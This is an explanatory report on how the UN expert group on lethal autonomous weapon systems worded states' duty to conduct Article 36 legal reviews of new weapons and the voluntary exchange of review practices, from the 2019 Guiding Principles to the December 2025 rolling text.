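# Legal reviews of autonomous weapons in the texts of the UN expert group in Geneva, 2019 to 2026

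## What a legal review is, and what states disclose about theirs

A legal review is a state's own assessment of whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Most states have a treaty duty to carry one out whenever they take up a new weapon. The duty dates from 1977 and is not specific to autonomous weapons, but it has become a regular subject of the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are, roughly, weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator performing those steps. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 and adopts its conclusions by consensus. Its texts on legal reviews cover both the duty to review weapons and whether states should tell one another how they conduct their reviews.

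### Article 36

The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that party. The words "means or method" extend the duty beyond hardware to how forces expect to use it. *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued at a UN event that these words could also cover cyber operations and AI systems that support military decisions.

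The standard handbook is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It ties the timing of reviews to the four stages of procurement named in the article. A state that makes a weapon should review it at the design stage, again during development and testing, and in any case before signing a production contract. A state that buys a weapon should finish its review before the purchase agreement, and it has to do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's assurance or another state's review. A state should review a weapon again if it is modified or if new evidence emerges about its performance. Starting early also saves money, since procurement can take years and the state can't use a weapon that turns out to be illegal.

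Article 36 leaves the choice of reviewer to each state. Six states had given the ICRC their procedures by 2006. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States assigned reviews to a senior military lawyer who consulted doctors, engineers and other experts. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions. Under Sweden's ordinance, for example, if a project fails review, the reviewing body urges changes to its design, limits on its use or a different weapon.

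Sources disagree about how formal a review must be. Lawand and colleagues read Article 36 as requiring a standing procedure, ready for any new weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, holds that an ad hoc committee or a single official satisfies the article, and so in principle does a field commander with a legal adviser, provided the reviewer has the necessary expertise. He doubts that a field commander would have that expertise for AI-enabled weapons. So even states that accept the duty may disagree about whether a given state is fulfilling it.

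The Protocol does not oblige a state to publish what a review concludes or to show the conclusion to other governments. Article 84 does require parties to send one another the "laws and regulations" they adopt to apply the Protocol, and Lawand and colleagues reasonably take this to include review procedures. But a ministry reluctant to share its procedure could argue that an internal instruction is neither a law nor a regulation. Of the six procedures the ICRC had in 2006, only Sweden's was a government ordinance; the other five were instructions, directives or orders of defence ministries. France and the United Kingdom, both bound by the Protocol at the time, told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under ministry instructions and did not make the instructions available.

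### The states outside the Protocol

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, including Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Several other military powers are not parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed in December 1977 but not ratified. India, Israel, Türkiye, Indonesia and Singapore are not on the list.

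Some states outside the Protocol review weapons anyway. The United States set up a formal review mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. It treats reviews as defence department policy, and Buchan quotes its statement that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Customary law binds all states through general practice, whether or not they have joined a treaty. Israel has called legal reviews the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but has not called them an obligation. Buchan knows of no other state outside the Protocol that carries them out.

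The ICRC argues for a universal duty on different grounds. Its 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, derives a duty to review from Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees that a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but he distinguishes this duty from Article 36 of the Protocol, which also applies during study and development and covers all the international law that binds the state. On his account, India and Türkiye, which are not parties to the Protocol, must still review weapons, but they can do so later than its parties and only for compliance with IHL.

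### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through its own protocols, has 128 parties. They include parties to the Protocol and states outside it, such as the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye. In 2001, long before the CCW took up autonomy, its review conference urged states that did not yet conduct reviews like those in Article 36 to start.

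States discuss LAWS in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (the Group). The Dutch mission in Geneva explained in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the Group's latest mandate was its first to run for three years, with a report due to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group during this mandate, and the final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

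The Group decides by consensus, without voting, so a text passes only if no party objects. One delegation can hold up a whole report over a single sentence. CCW parties have used this power on procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which is produced by disarmament campaigners, says that Russia put obstacles in the way of civil society groups at the 2024 meeting of parties, which moved into informal mode. A later issue mentions states that refused to confirm the rules of procedure or blocked observers from attending. The campaigners want far stronger rules than the Group has produced, and their accounts reflect that, but the episodes still show how easily one party can use a veto.

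The rule directly affects how the Group drafts text on legal reviews. Each sentence has to be acceptable both to Belgium, which has a standing order implementing Article 36, and to the United States, which denies that the article binds it. Guiding Principle (e), the Group's 2019 principle on reviews, therefore refers to each state's own obligations and does not mention Article 36.

### Four meanings of transparency

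Delegates and scholars often call for "transparency" in legal reviews, and the word covers at least four different acts.

A state can disclose that it has a review procedure, as France and the United Kingdom did to the ICRC in 2006. This is easy to disclose, and other governments learn little from it.

A state can share its review method, including who sits on the committee, at what stage a project reaches the members, and what test data they demand. Voluntary exchange, as the Group's texts use the term, means that states may share these methods if they choose, and none has to disclose a review's findings.

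Sharing results means releasing what the reviewers concluded about a particular weapon. Military secrecy and the confidentiality of manufacturers' data make this difficult for governments. The ICRC encourages states to share results "to the extent feasible".

Accepting a common standard is a different kind of act, because it commits a state as well as informing others. Governments would agree on what a review must examine and how, and each could then hold the others' reviews against that measure. No such standard exists. As Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski put it, in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), there is "no internationally mandated format or method". (The Lieber Institute is a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point.)

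A state can be open in only some of these senses. When Lawand and colleagues wrote, most American review reports were unclassified, and the public could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The United States was therefore among the most open countries about results, even though it rejected the idea that Article 36 sets a standard for it.

### How little is public

No one has a reliable count of the states that review weapons. In April 2024, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, put the number at around 20 and said that a definite figure was hard to establish (UNODA 2024). Buchan gives "fewer than 20", but his source is a 2019 article, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, so his figure dates from 2019 or earlier. Either number is small compared with the more than 170 parties to the Protocol.

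Part of the shortfall may come from states that review weapons without disclosing it, and Buchan writes only that many parties "probably" fail to meet their obligation. Still, undisclosed reviews seem unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has sat in the Group on both academic and government delegations, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* that a handful of states appear to conduct reviews and "fewer still" have published any. He counts this among the good reasons why states that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons at first distrusted the subject of legal reviews.

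### What states have exchanged

The idea of voluntary exchange is older than the Group. In 2003 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all parties to the Geneva Conventions, tasked the ICRC with facilitating "the voluntary exchange of experience on review procedures". The 2006 guide followed, and for many years it was one of very few public resources on the subject. Government experts from ten countries commented on its drafts, but its account of state practice relies only on published procedures, so it repeatedly cites the same six states. The Strategist reported that the ICRC also brought together representatives of 13 countries for a three-day seminar in Australia in late 2018.

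The United Kingdom and Australia later convened expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Liivoja. The Australian series began in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. To prepare for it, researchers had gone through every written submission that states made to the Geneva talks from 2013 to 2023 and drawn out 18 points for discussion. The participants turned these into a list of 30 "elements of possible good practice". The list is the closest thing so far to a common standard, but it is not binding. Sanders and Cavdarski found that states' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed over the ten years of submissions.

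The second Sydney meeting took place on 16–18 April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists eight countries whose experts took part: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries conduct reviews and how they handle autonomy and AI. The stated aim was to share practices and did not extend to findings on particular weapons.

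Singapore and the United States attended although they are outside the Protocol, so the format does not put off every non-party. But Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye were absent, and Wolf and colleagues describe a community of "like-minded States". If sharing information about reviews builds confidence between governments, as they argue, it did so mostly among governments that already had a fair amount of confidence in each other.

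Several side events in 2024 reached a wider audience but gave less detail. At the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons in April, UNODA and the ICRC held a panel where Nakamitsu announced an online portal for states to share policy, practice and lessons learned. According to UNODA, Georgia Hinds of the ICRC said that an update of the 2006 guide was coming, and cautioned that a state cannot learn from a review whether the law itself is adequate. France, Japan and Brazil hosted an event on national review processes during the Group's August session. Australia also submitted a working paper on its expert meetings for that session, and held another event with France in Seoul in September. In October UNODA invited the Netherlands, the ICRC and SIPRI to argue for voluntary exchange, and expected its portal to open in 2025.

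Australia held the third meeting in its series on 10–11 March 2025, at the UN building in Geneva. The meeting's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), states that the aim was again to share national practices voluntarily, and that government experts again spent the first day on presentations. In October 2025 the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo scheduled a week-long training course on reviewing weapons that use new technology, including autonomous weapons.

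National procedures have changed too. Estonia and Finland have formalised theirs, and France has issued instructions to guide its reviews. Liivoja thinks the Group's debates contributed to these changes, though he grants that it is hard to tell cause from coincidence. A state can formalise a procedure without publishing it, so the changes are better evidence of wider compliance than of openness.

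The Netherlands has gone furthest towards publishing results. It has had a review commission since 1978, and the ministerial decision that now governs the commission appeared in the official gazette in 2014. The commission's secretary, Hans Boddens Hosang, describes how its opinions have been handled in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Until 2019 the defence ministry treated them as "sensitive" and kept them from the public, although it was willing to share the commission's work with other governments. The ministry was still withholding the opinions in 2017, when the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a working paper to the Group encouraging states to share their experience of reviews. In 2019 the commission proposed re-examining all its past opinions. A year later it advised the minister to release almost all of them and to publish new ones routinely wherever possible.

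The ministry still blacks out commercially sensitive details, such as proprietary components, and information about military capabilities, and it can put classified data in a closed annex. It may also withhold what another state has supplied in confidence or under export restrictions. But Boddens Hosang advises checking first whether the manufacturer or the armed forces have already made the information public, which they often have. He points out that a review shows that the forces have a weapon, which is usually less sensitive than how they use it in a particular operation. He heads the ministry's international law department, so he is describing his own office's policy when he says the benefits of disclosure "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations". The opinions are on the government's website, in Dutch.

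## The 2019 Guiding Principles and the first wording on voluntary exchange

By the end of 2019 the Group had agreed wording on the duty to review weapons and on exchanging information about reviews, but in separate texts. The duty is in Guiding Principle (e), which the CCW parties endorsed that November. Information exchange appears only in the conclusions of the report the Group adopted in August.

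### From ten principles to eleven

The principle on legal reviews, then lettered (d), dates from 2018. The UN's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it among ten "Possible Guiding Principles", which the Group affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Others state that IHL applies fully to all weapons and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them.

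The Group dropped the word "possible" at its March 2019 session. ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that follows the talks, called this the session's only concrete progress. In August the Group added a principle on human-machine interaction in third place, which moved the principle on legal reviews to (e) without changing its wording.

Delegates disagreed sharply over the new principle (c). Ray Acheson, a disarmament campaigner, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* (2019) that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any mention of "human control", and that the last meeting ran until 03:08 on 22 August. The principle refers instead to "human-machine interaction". The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting of 13–15 November and annexed them to the meeting's *Final report* (2019).

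### Principle (e), phrase by phrase

Most of the principle comes directly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The small differences between the two texts let states that are not party to the Protocol accept the principle.

| | Article 36 | Guiding Principle (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The Protocol itself | "In accordance with States' obligations under international law" |
| Who must act | "a High Contracting Party is under an obligation to determine" | "determination must be made" |
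| When | Study, development, acquisition or adoption | The same |
| Of what | "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" | The same |
| Against which law | The Protocol and any other rule that applies to the party | "international law" |

The opening phrase matters most. Liivoja explains in the Lieber Institute series that it accommodates states that have not joined the Protocol. The phrase does not settle what duties those states have.

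The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article, read the phrase in much the same way but was more critical of it. In the organisation's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes argued that the phrase ties the duty to its treaty source and so avoids implying that the whole duty is customary law.

The drafters also did not name the party that has to act. Still, "must" is fairly strong for a text of this kind, since six of the other principles use only "should". Article 36 limits the review to rules that apply to the state concerned, but the principle refers to "international law" without any limit. Read alone, the term could include treaties the state has never joined, but the principle's opening phrase makes this reading hard to sustain.

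Liivoja gives two reasons why the principle refers to "a new weapon" and not to LAWS. Copying Article 36 was convenient, and some delegations were anxious about acknowledging that autonomous weapons exist or appearing to legitimise their use. A government that wants a ban has reason to avoid wording that implies such a weapon might pass a review. But principle (a) mentions the "potential development and use" of LAWS by name, so anxiety can't be the whole explanation. Convenience was probably the bigger reason. By December 2025 the UN's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) used "LAWS" instead of "a new weapon".

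The word "new" does not settle whether a state must review a self-learning system again every time the system changes itself, a question delegations raised in 2018. Elsewhere in that year's report, the Group agreed that states must review, "as applicable", modifications that significantly change how they use an existing weapon, but it did not include this in the principle.

Nor does the principle mention exchange. A state can comply with it in complete secrecy, without even disclosing that it has a review procedure.

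Moyes concluded that principle (e) "does not add anything of value". He is right as a matter of law, because a state that had no duty to review weapons before November 2019 had none afterwards. He saw more promise in principle (g), under which risk assessments "should be part of" the development of emerging technologies in any weapon. That principle has no opening phrase about existing obligations, so he thought it arguably reinforced the duty to review without depending on a treaty.

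### What states proposed on exchange

The Dutch and Swiss paper of 2017 had encouraged states to share their experience of reviews. Australia did so in a paper on its Article 36 review process in August 2018 and another on its "system of control" in March 2019. Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin describe this system, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, as a set of measures to ensure that humans direct military capabilities from design to use. Moyes criticised the second paper because he thought that Australia, like the United Kingdom before it, was treating autonomy as a problem for bureaucratic mechanisms without answering the central questions.

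Argentina wanted common standards as well as openness. In a 2018 working paper, it had compared procedures for reviewing weapons that a state studies, develops, buys or adopts. It found that procedures designed for purchases were the weakest, because they lack the technical and scientific elements of a robust review. Importing states mostly use these procedures.

Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) called for "some standardization of a more universal nature", starting with a compendium of good national practices for reviewing purchases. Argentina also suggested comparing the procedures that states use when they study, develop or adopt weapons. It invited every state to fill in a questionnaire and send it, with the relevant legislation, to the Argentine government.

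Most of the questions are about method: who sits on the reviewing body, which experts take part, whether its decision is binding and whether anyone can appeal. A few go further, such as whether the state relies on another country's review when it buys a weapon and whether it has ever rejected a purchase. An honest answer to the last question would disclose something about results, though not about a named weapon. Argentina also invoked Article 84 of the Protocol, which already requires parties to share their laws and regulations. On that reading, part of the exchange was mandatory for those parties.

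Other delegations had similar ideas. The Chair's summary attached to the 2018 report records support for harmonising reviews and for "internationally agreed norms and standards". Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that delegations at the March 2019 session discussed a compendium of best practices, an annual reporting mechanism on the development of LAWS, and a checklist or toolkit. The European Union and the Netherlands argued for more transparent reviews and for sharing best practices, so that other states could comply better with IHL.

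The objection that reviews are a national matter had already come up in 2018. Delegations asked who could develop international standards for reviews and how anyone would monitor them. Some worried that verifying another state's reviews could be "tantamount to interference in the national affairs of a State". The summary does not name these delegations. ICT4Peace recorded Russia and Israel arguing in March 2019 that each state should decide its own level of human oversight over weapons. That position is closely related, but it doesn't show that either state raised the objection about reviews.

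Austria started from the same premise but reached a different conclusion. It noted that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not contribute to the development of international standards, and it therefore doubted that they were enough.

### The conclusion in the 2019 report

In paragraph 17 of its 2019 report, the Group concluded that national legal reviews are "a useful tool" for assessing whether an autonomous weapon would break any rule of international law "applicable to that State". It added that States are free to decide how to conduct reviews, but that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be beneficial, bearing in mind national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

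This wording was nearly dropped. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five drafts of the conclusions between 19 May and 21 August. In May the Chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, arranged the draft conclusions as sub-points under the Guiding Principles, which could have tied exchange directly to the principle on reviews. The final report keeps principles and conclusions separate. Acheson writes that legal reviews "came under attack" in August, and that the Chair insisted on keeping them because they had wide support and the Group had discussed them at length. She does not identify who attacked them, but says that mostly western European countries had put reviews at the centre of the talks. She also complains that the Chair did not defend human control in the same way, though it had at least as much support.

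The UN *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows that states accepted that exchange might be useful but did not agree on a procedure to make it regular. Gjorgjinski counted paragraph 17 among those that "enjoyed consensus on ideas and concepts as worded". He put the calls for greater transparency, and for an annual review mechanism through the CCW, in a part reserved for points without consensus.

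Each qualifier in the conclusion protects something that one of the proposals had put at risk. Because reviews are "national", no outside body can verify them. States are free to choose the means, which protects those whose procedures differ and rules out the standardisation that Argentina wanted. Because exchange is "voluntary", states have no duty to report.

The 2019 consensus wording that exchange on legal reviews "could be beneficial" is weaker than what the Group had accepted a year earlier on a related subject. In 2018 it agreed that states should develop procedures for verifying and certifying weapons where feasible, and that "the experience of applying such procedures should be shared". The Chair's summary that year also recorded agreement that sharing national practices on legal reviews "would be of value". The 2019 wording is not clearly a retreat, because certification differs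 from legal review and a Chair's summary is not consensus text.

The two caveats also date from 2018, when the Group attached them to the sentence on certification and to another on ethics reviews. The national security caveat protects what a review can reveal about a weapon's limits. In March 2019, for example, according to Digital Watch, a delegation (evidently the American one) described tests of a radar that traces enemy mortar fire to its source. The radar acquired targets well but had trouble telling some kinds of projectile apart and sometimes gave false warnings. An enemy could use that information, but the delegation offered to send a link to the findings, so governments do sometimes judge the risk acceptable.

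The commercial caveat protects manufacturers, whose designs and software a reviewing state may have seen under a promise of confidentiality. It is likely to most affect the importing states that Argentina was concerned about, because they lack technical knowledge about the weapons they buy and the caveat gives the seller's government a reason to withhold it.

Neither caveat was strictly necessary, because a state can decline a voluntary exchange without giving a reason. But the caveats make refusal respectable, and they give cautious governments agreed language to reuse if anyone later proposes a stronger text. Both caveats reappeared in the rolling text in 2025.

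### Reviews as a substitute for new law

The debate over exchange took place amid a larger suspicion, which predated 2019, that some governments were offering reviews in place of new rules. In a briefing for the 2016 talks, the organisation Article 36 (2016) reported that civil society organisations and a few states questioned whether improving national reviews was the best approach to LAWS at that stage. In its summary of the briefing, it nevertheless called wider reviews, and the sharing of procedures, "welcome and necessary".

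Much of the suspicion came from who was recommending reviews. According to Liivoja, the states most vocal about them in the Group were at first "dead set against" any legally binding measures. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020) records that Russia and the United States still opposed both a binding instrument and political measures at the end of 2019, arguing that existing law was sufficient. ICT4Peace described reviews as a "fall back option" if states could agree on neither a treaty nor a political declaration. On that view, a government that wanted negotiations to fail had good reason to praise reviews.

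Moyes had a similar complaint about the Guiding Principles as a whole. France and Germany had presented them, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, as a political declaration on LAWS. He pointed out that this let both governments argue that they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the text of the principles had not changed. His colleague Maya Brehm, in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW* (2019), doubted that the principles would influence weapons development at all, since they do not commit states to particular behaviour.

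The suspicion does not fit Argentina, which made the most ambitious proposals on reviews and was also on ICT4Peace's list of 28 states calling for a ban. Argentina said its questionnaire would complement any other option, including a treaty, and argued that stronger national reviews would help states apply any new measures they adopted.

Liivoja made the same argument at greater length in 2024. He argues that reviews and new law do not contradict each other, because a review is how a state checks a weapon against the law that binds it, including any new treaty it joins. If states agreed to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, someone would have to examine each system and decide whether it was unpredictable, which would be much harder than recognising an anti-personnel mine. Without effective national reviews, he argues, a new treaty would have negligible effect.

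Liivoja's argument convincingly explains why a treaty would need reviews, but it does not show that reviews would be enough without one. A reviewer can apply only existing law, and one delegation argued in March 2019 that this law would probably prove inadequate for LAWS, as it had for cluster munitions before states banned them. The argument also doesn't resolve the political worry, because a government can sincerely support reviews and still use them to put off negotiations.

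Supporters of new rules seem to have grown more comfortable with reviews. In 2020 the Group's next Chair, Jānis Kārkliņš, wrote a paper on the points common to states' written comments. According to SIPRI, one was that states must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of LAWS technologies when they conduct Article 36 reviews. A 2022 UN working paper that proposed limits on targets and on the duration and area of use also restated the duty to review weapons. It said reviews were "not sufficient" to deal with every issue but played "an important complementary role".

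## From the 2023 report to the rolling text of 2024 and 2025

In May 2023 the Group put the duty to review weapons and the exchange of practices in one paragraph, after keeping them in separate texts in 2019. It also encouraged this exchange, which it had called only potentially beneficial in 2019. But it dropped a draft that listed what a reviewer of an autonomous weapon should consider. From 2024 the Group worked on the rolling text, a series of drafts by its Chair. The December 2025 version explicitly mentions lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and covers modified weapons, but it only recommends reviews.

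### Proposals on reviews in 2022 and 2023

The Group did not agree on conclusions for its work in 2020 or 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2022 states put forward several competing proposals. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, compares them.

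In 2019 Argentina had asked states to fill in a voluntary questionnaire. In July 2022 it and seven other states proposed a treaty, a draft Protocol VI to the CCW, which had 14 sponsors by May 2023. One of the draft's seven articles concerns weapon reviews. Parties would have to report every year on their compliance with the protocol, and the CCW's support unit would circulate the reports to all parties before an annual conference. A party would presumably have to cover its weapon reviews in these reports. Of the proposals that Anand and Puscas describe, this one comes closest to compulsory disclosure, though they mention no duty to release a review's findings. A party might meet the reporting requirement by stating that it has a review procedure.

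China wanted each state to choose its own measures for reducing risk, but it supported exchanges about them through case studies and workshops. This suggests that voluntary exchanges could appeal to states beyond the like-minded group that met in Sydney, at least on the related subject of risk reduction.

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022), in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*, offered a non-binding text with a full section on reviews. Most of it repeated what the Group had already agreed, including the 2019 sentence on exchange with both of its caveats, on national security and commercial secrets. The new part was a list of four good practices:

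- The reviewer considers whether the weapon is unlawful by nature, for example because it is inherently indiscriminate.
- The reviewer checks whether a CCW protocol or another rule on particular types of weapon applies.
- The reviewer works with an appropriate understanding of the weapon's capabilities, limits, planned uses and likely effects.
- The reviewer advises on practical measures that would help forces use the weapon lawfully.

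The six states also proposed that CCW parties declare that they "intend to" share their policies and experience, again voluntarily and with both caveats. This would have gone further than the 2019 remark that exchange "could be beneficial".

A year later, the same six states offered less in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which mention legal reviews once, in a list of measures that states "should" take during development. A review would consider whether the weapon can comply with two basic rules of IHL: distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage. None of the seven articles deals with exchange, which could be covered only through an annex that compiles the Group's earlier conclusions.

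The six states probably left out exchange more because of the kind of text they were writing than because they objected to sharing. They meant the articles to clarify what existing IHL requires, and they did not think it required exchange. Australia and Japan continued to promote exchange in 2024.

### The March 2023 debate

When the Group met in March 2023, the Chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, counted 39 speakers on legal reviews. Only the definition of LAWS and the application of IHL drew more. In *Closing Remarks of the Chair*, Damico (2023) noted that some delegations thought reviews might be a "low-hanging fruit" and that every proposal from 2022 and 2023 stressed their importance.

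Delegations still disagreed on whether each state should conduct reviews at its own discretion or the Group should agree on standards and oversight, such as a code of conduct. SIPRI lists this among the old disputes the Group repeated in 2023. Damico added that delegations needed to discuss when a change to a weapon should trigger a new review.

Damico suggested that states voluntarily share their practices, with due respect for national security and proprietary rights. A common standard might eventually "emanate naturally" from these exchanges. Openly presenting the scheme as a step towards a common standard gave supporters of standards a reason to accept it, but may also have made it less attractive to governments that opposed any such standard.

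### The Chair's draft of May 2023

Damico's draft for the May session, the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), is dated 6 May. Under paragraph 25, which dealt specifically with reviews of LAWS, reviewers "should consider" a weapon's technical performance, its intended use, and its possible tasks and types of target. Exchanging best practices "could enhance adequate assessments for compliance". The word "voluntary" did not appear, nor did the two caveats, although Damico had raised both concerns in March. With this wording, cautious governments would have had less justification for declining to share their practices.

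The draft's review duty was weaker than that in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Under the draft, reviews "must seek to assess" whether weapons "are capable of being used in conformity" with international law. A reviewer who tried and reached no conclusion would arguably have complied. The test was also easy to pass, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere, for instance against a warship far from civilians. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful in "some or all circumstances", so its reviewers must also look for settings in which its use would be unlawful.

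Sri Lanka (2023) objected on these grounds on 17 May. It told the Group not to accept obligations weaker than those in Article 36, asked for the words "in some or all circumstances", and supported Switzerland and Ireland, which wanted to delete "seek to". It also wanted reviews to span a weapon's whole life cycle and to cover human rights law as well as IHL. But it warned that reviews of autonomous weapons would be expensive because they need technical, medical, legal and operational expertise, and because increasingly sophisticated weapons would need frequent review. The draft allowed for such difficulties with the phrase "taking into account existing capacities and capabilities". If that phrase referred to the reviewing state's capacities, a poorer state could have used it to justify a less thorough review.

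### The paragraph the Group adopted

The Group adopted its report on Friday 19 May, after negotiations that ran late into the night. Paragraph 23 replaced Damico's text on reviews. In the French edition, *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), the paragraph's first sentence follows Guiding Principle (e) almost word for word, so it refers to a new weapon and not to LAWS. The second sentence encourages states to share relevant best practices voluntarily and includes both caveats.

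The French text expresses the duty as "il convient", literally "it is appropriate". This phrase can translate either "must" or "should", so it is poor evidence that the Group softened the "must" of 2019.

Sri Lanka therefore got much of what it wanted on the duty to conduct reviews. The Group removed "seek to" and added "in some or all circumstances". But it made these changes by returning to its 2019 principle, and in doing so it dropped everything in the draft that was specific to autonomous weapons, including the list of what reviewers should consider. That list was probably hard to keep because it was a mild form of the guidance that some states wanted to leave to national discretion.

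In *Autonomous weapons* (2023), the ICRC regretted that the Group had also dropped the draft's widely supported description of an autonomous weapon. It noted that the Group had left out a requirement for systems to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable, although most delegations had backed it. Majority support was not enough to keep the requirement because the Group decides by consensus. The requirement would have given legal reviewers more definite criteria.

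The adopted paragraph is somewhat stronger on exchange than the 2019 conclusion. The Group now encouraged exchange and did not repeat its statement that states are free to decide how to conduct reviews. A government could still rely on that statement, because the Group stressed the importance of its earlier conclusions elsewhere in the 2023 report. Unlike Damico, the Group gave no reason why exchange would be useful.

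Some later commentary confuses the draft with the adopted text. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute in 2024, quotes Damico's draft paragraph as the Group's consensus conclusion, though the Group never adopted that wording, and praises its attention to the quality of reviews. Liivoja attributes the "muted language" on exchange to the national security and commercial sensitivities that many states repeatedly raised. This fits the adopted paragraph better than the draft, which mentioned neither.

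Campaigners thought the result was far too weak. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, complained that a state whose review finds a weapon unlawful need not refrain from developing or using it, and is "only encouraged to exchange best practices about it". This is partly unfair, because paragraph 21 of the same report rules out using weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Acheson has a stronger case on development, and the ICRC also criticised the paragraph 21 prohibition for covering only use.

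### The rolling text from July 2024 to December 2025

The CCW parties then asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the elements could become part of a treaty or of something weaker. Robert in den Bosch, the new Chair, collected them in the rolling text, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. The table compares the two texts of May 2023 with the version he prepared for the August 2024 session and the December 2025 version.

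| | Verb for reviews | Verb for exchange | Caveats | Modified weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's draft, 6 May 2023 | "must seek to assess" | "could enhance" | None | Not covered |
| Adopted report, 19 May 2023 | "il convient" ("must" or "should") | States are encouraged to share | Both | Not covered |
| Rolling text, 26 July 2024 | "should conduct" | No mention of exchange | None | Not covered |
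| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | "should" | "is encouraged" | Both | States "should" ensure review of significant changes |

The July 2024 version had one sentence on reviews, which said that states "should conduct legal reviews of LAWS to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations", its expected circumstances of use and its likely effects. This closely resembles the third good practice in the six states' 2022 paper, but the six states treated understanding the weapon as something a reviewer needs in order to judge its legality. The sentence in the rolling text made understanding the purpose of the review and did not mention legality, so read literally it described a technical evaluation.

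The campaign organisation Article 36 commented on this version almost line by line to help delegations prepare, but its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) do not mention the sentence about reviews. The organisation's priorities were a ban on systems that target people and a requirement for meaningful human control. It also predicted that states would weaken the text during the session.

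In den Bosch issued three updates during the last week of August, all on the definition of LAWS, and a fuller revision on 8 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Box IV, one of five in the November version, covered what states should do before using LAWS and, as applicable, throughout the weapons' life cycle. Article 36 again made no comment on legal reviews in its briefing on this version, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*. It was more positive about the text's general direction, but it found no clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its effects. It wanted Box IV rewritten to ensure that development produces systems users can understand.

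The Chair revised the text again in May and December 2025. Box IV of the Group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, separates two tasks that the July 2024 sentence had merged. Under one item, States should conduct legal reviews to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of LAWS in some or all circumstances. Under another, they should use testing, training and guidance to ensure that commanders and operators understand the weapons. This partly meets what Article 36 had asked for, though only as a recommendation.

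The sentence on exchange is nearly the same as in the 2023 report, but it drops "best" from "best practices", so states are to exchange "relevant practices". The change may be only editorial, but it suits governments that are willing to describe their procedures and do not want them treated as a model.

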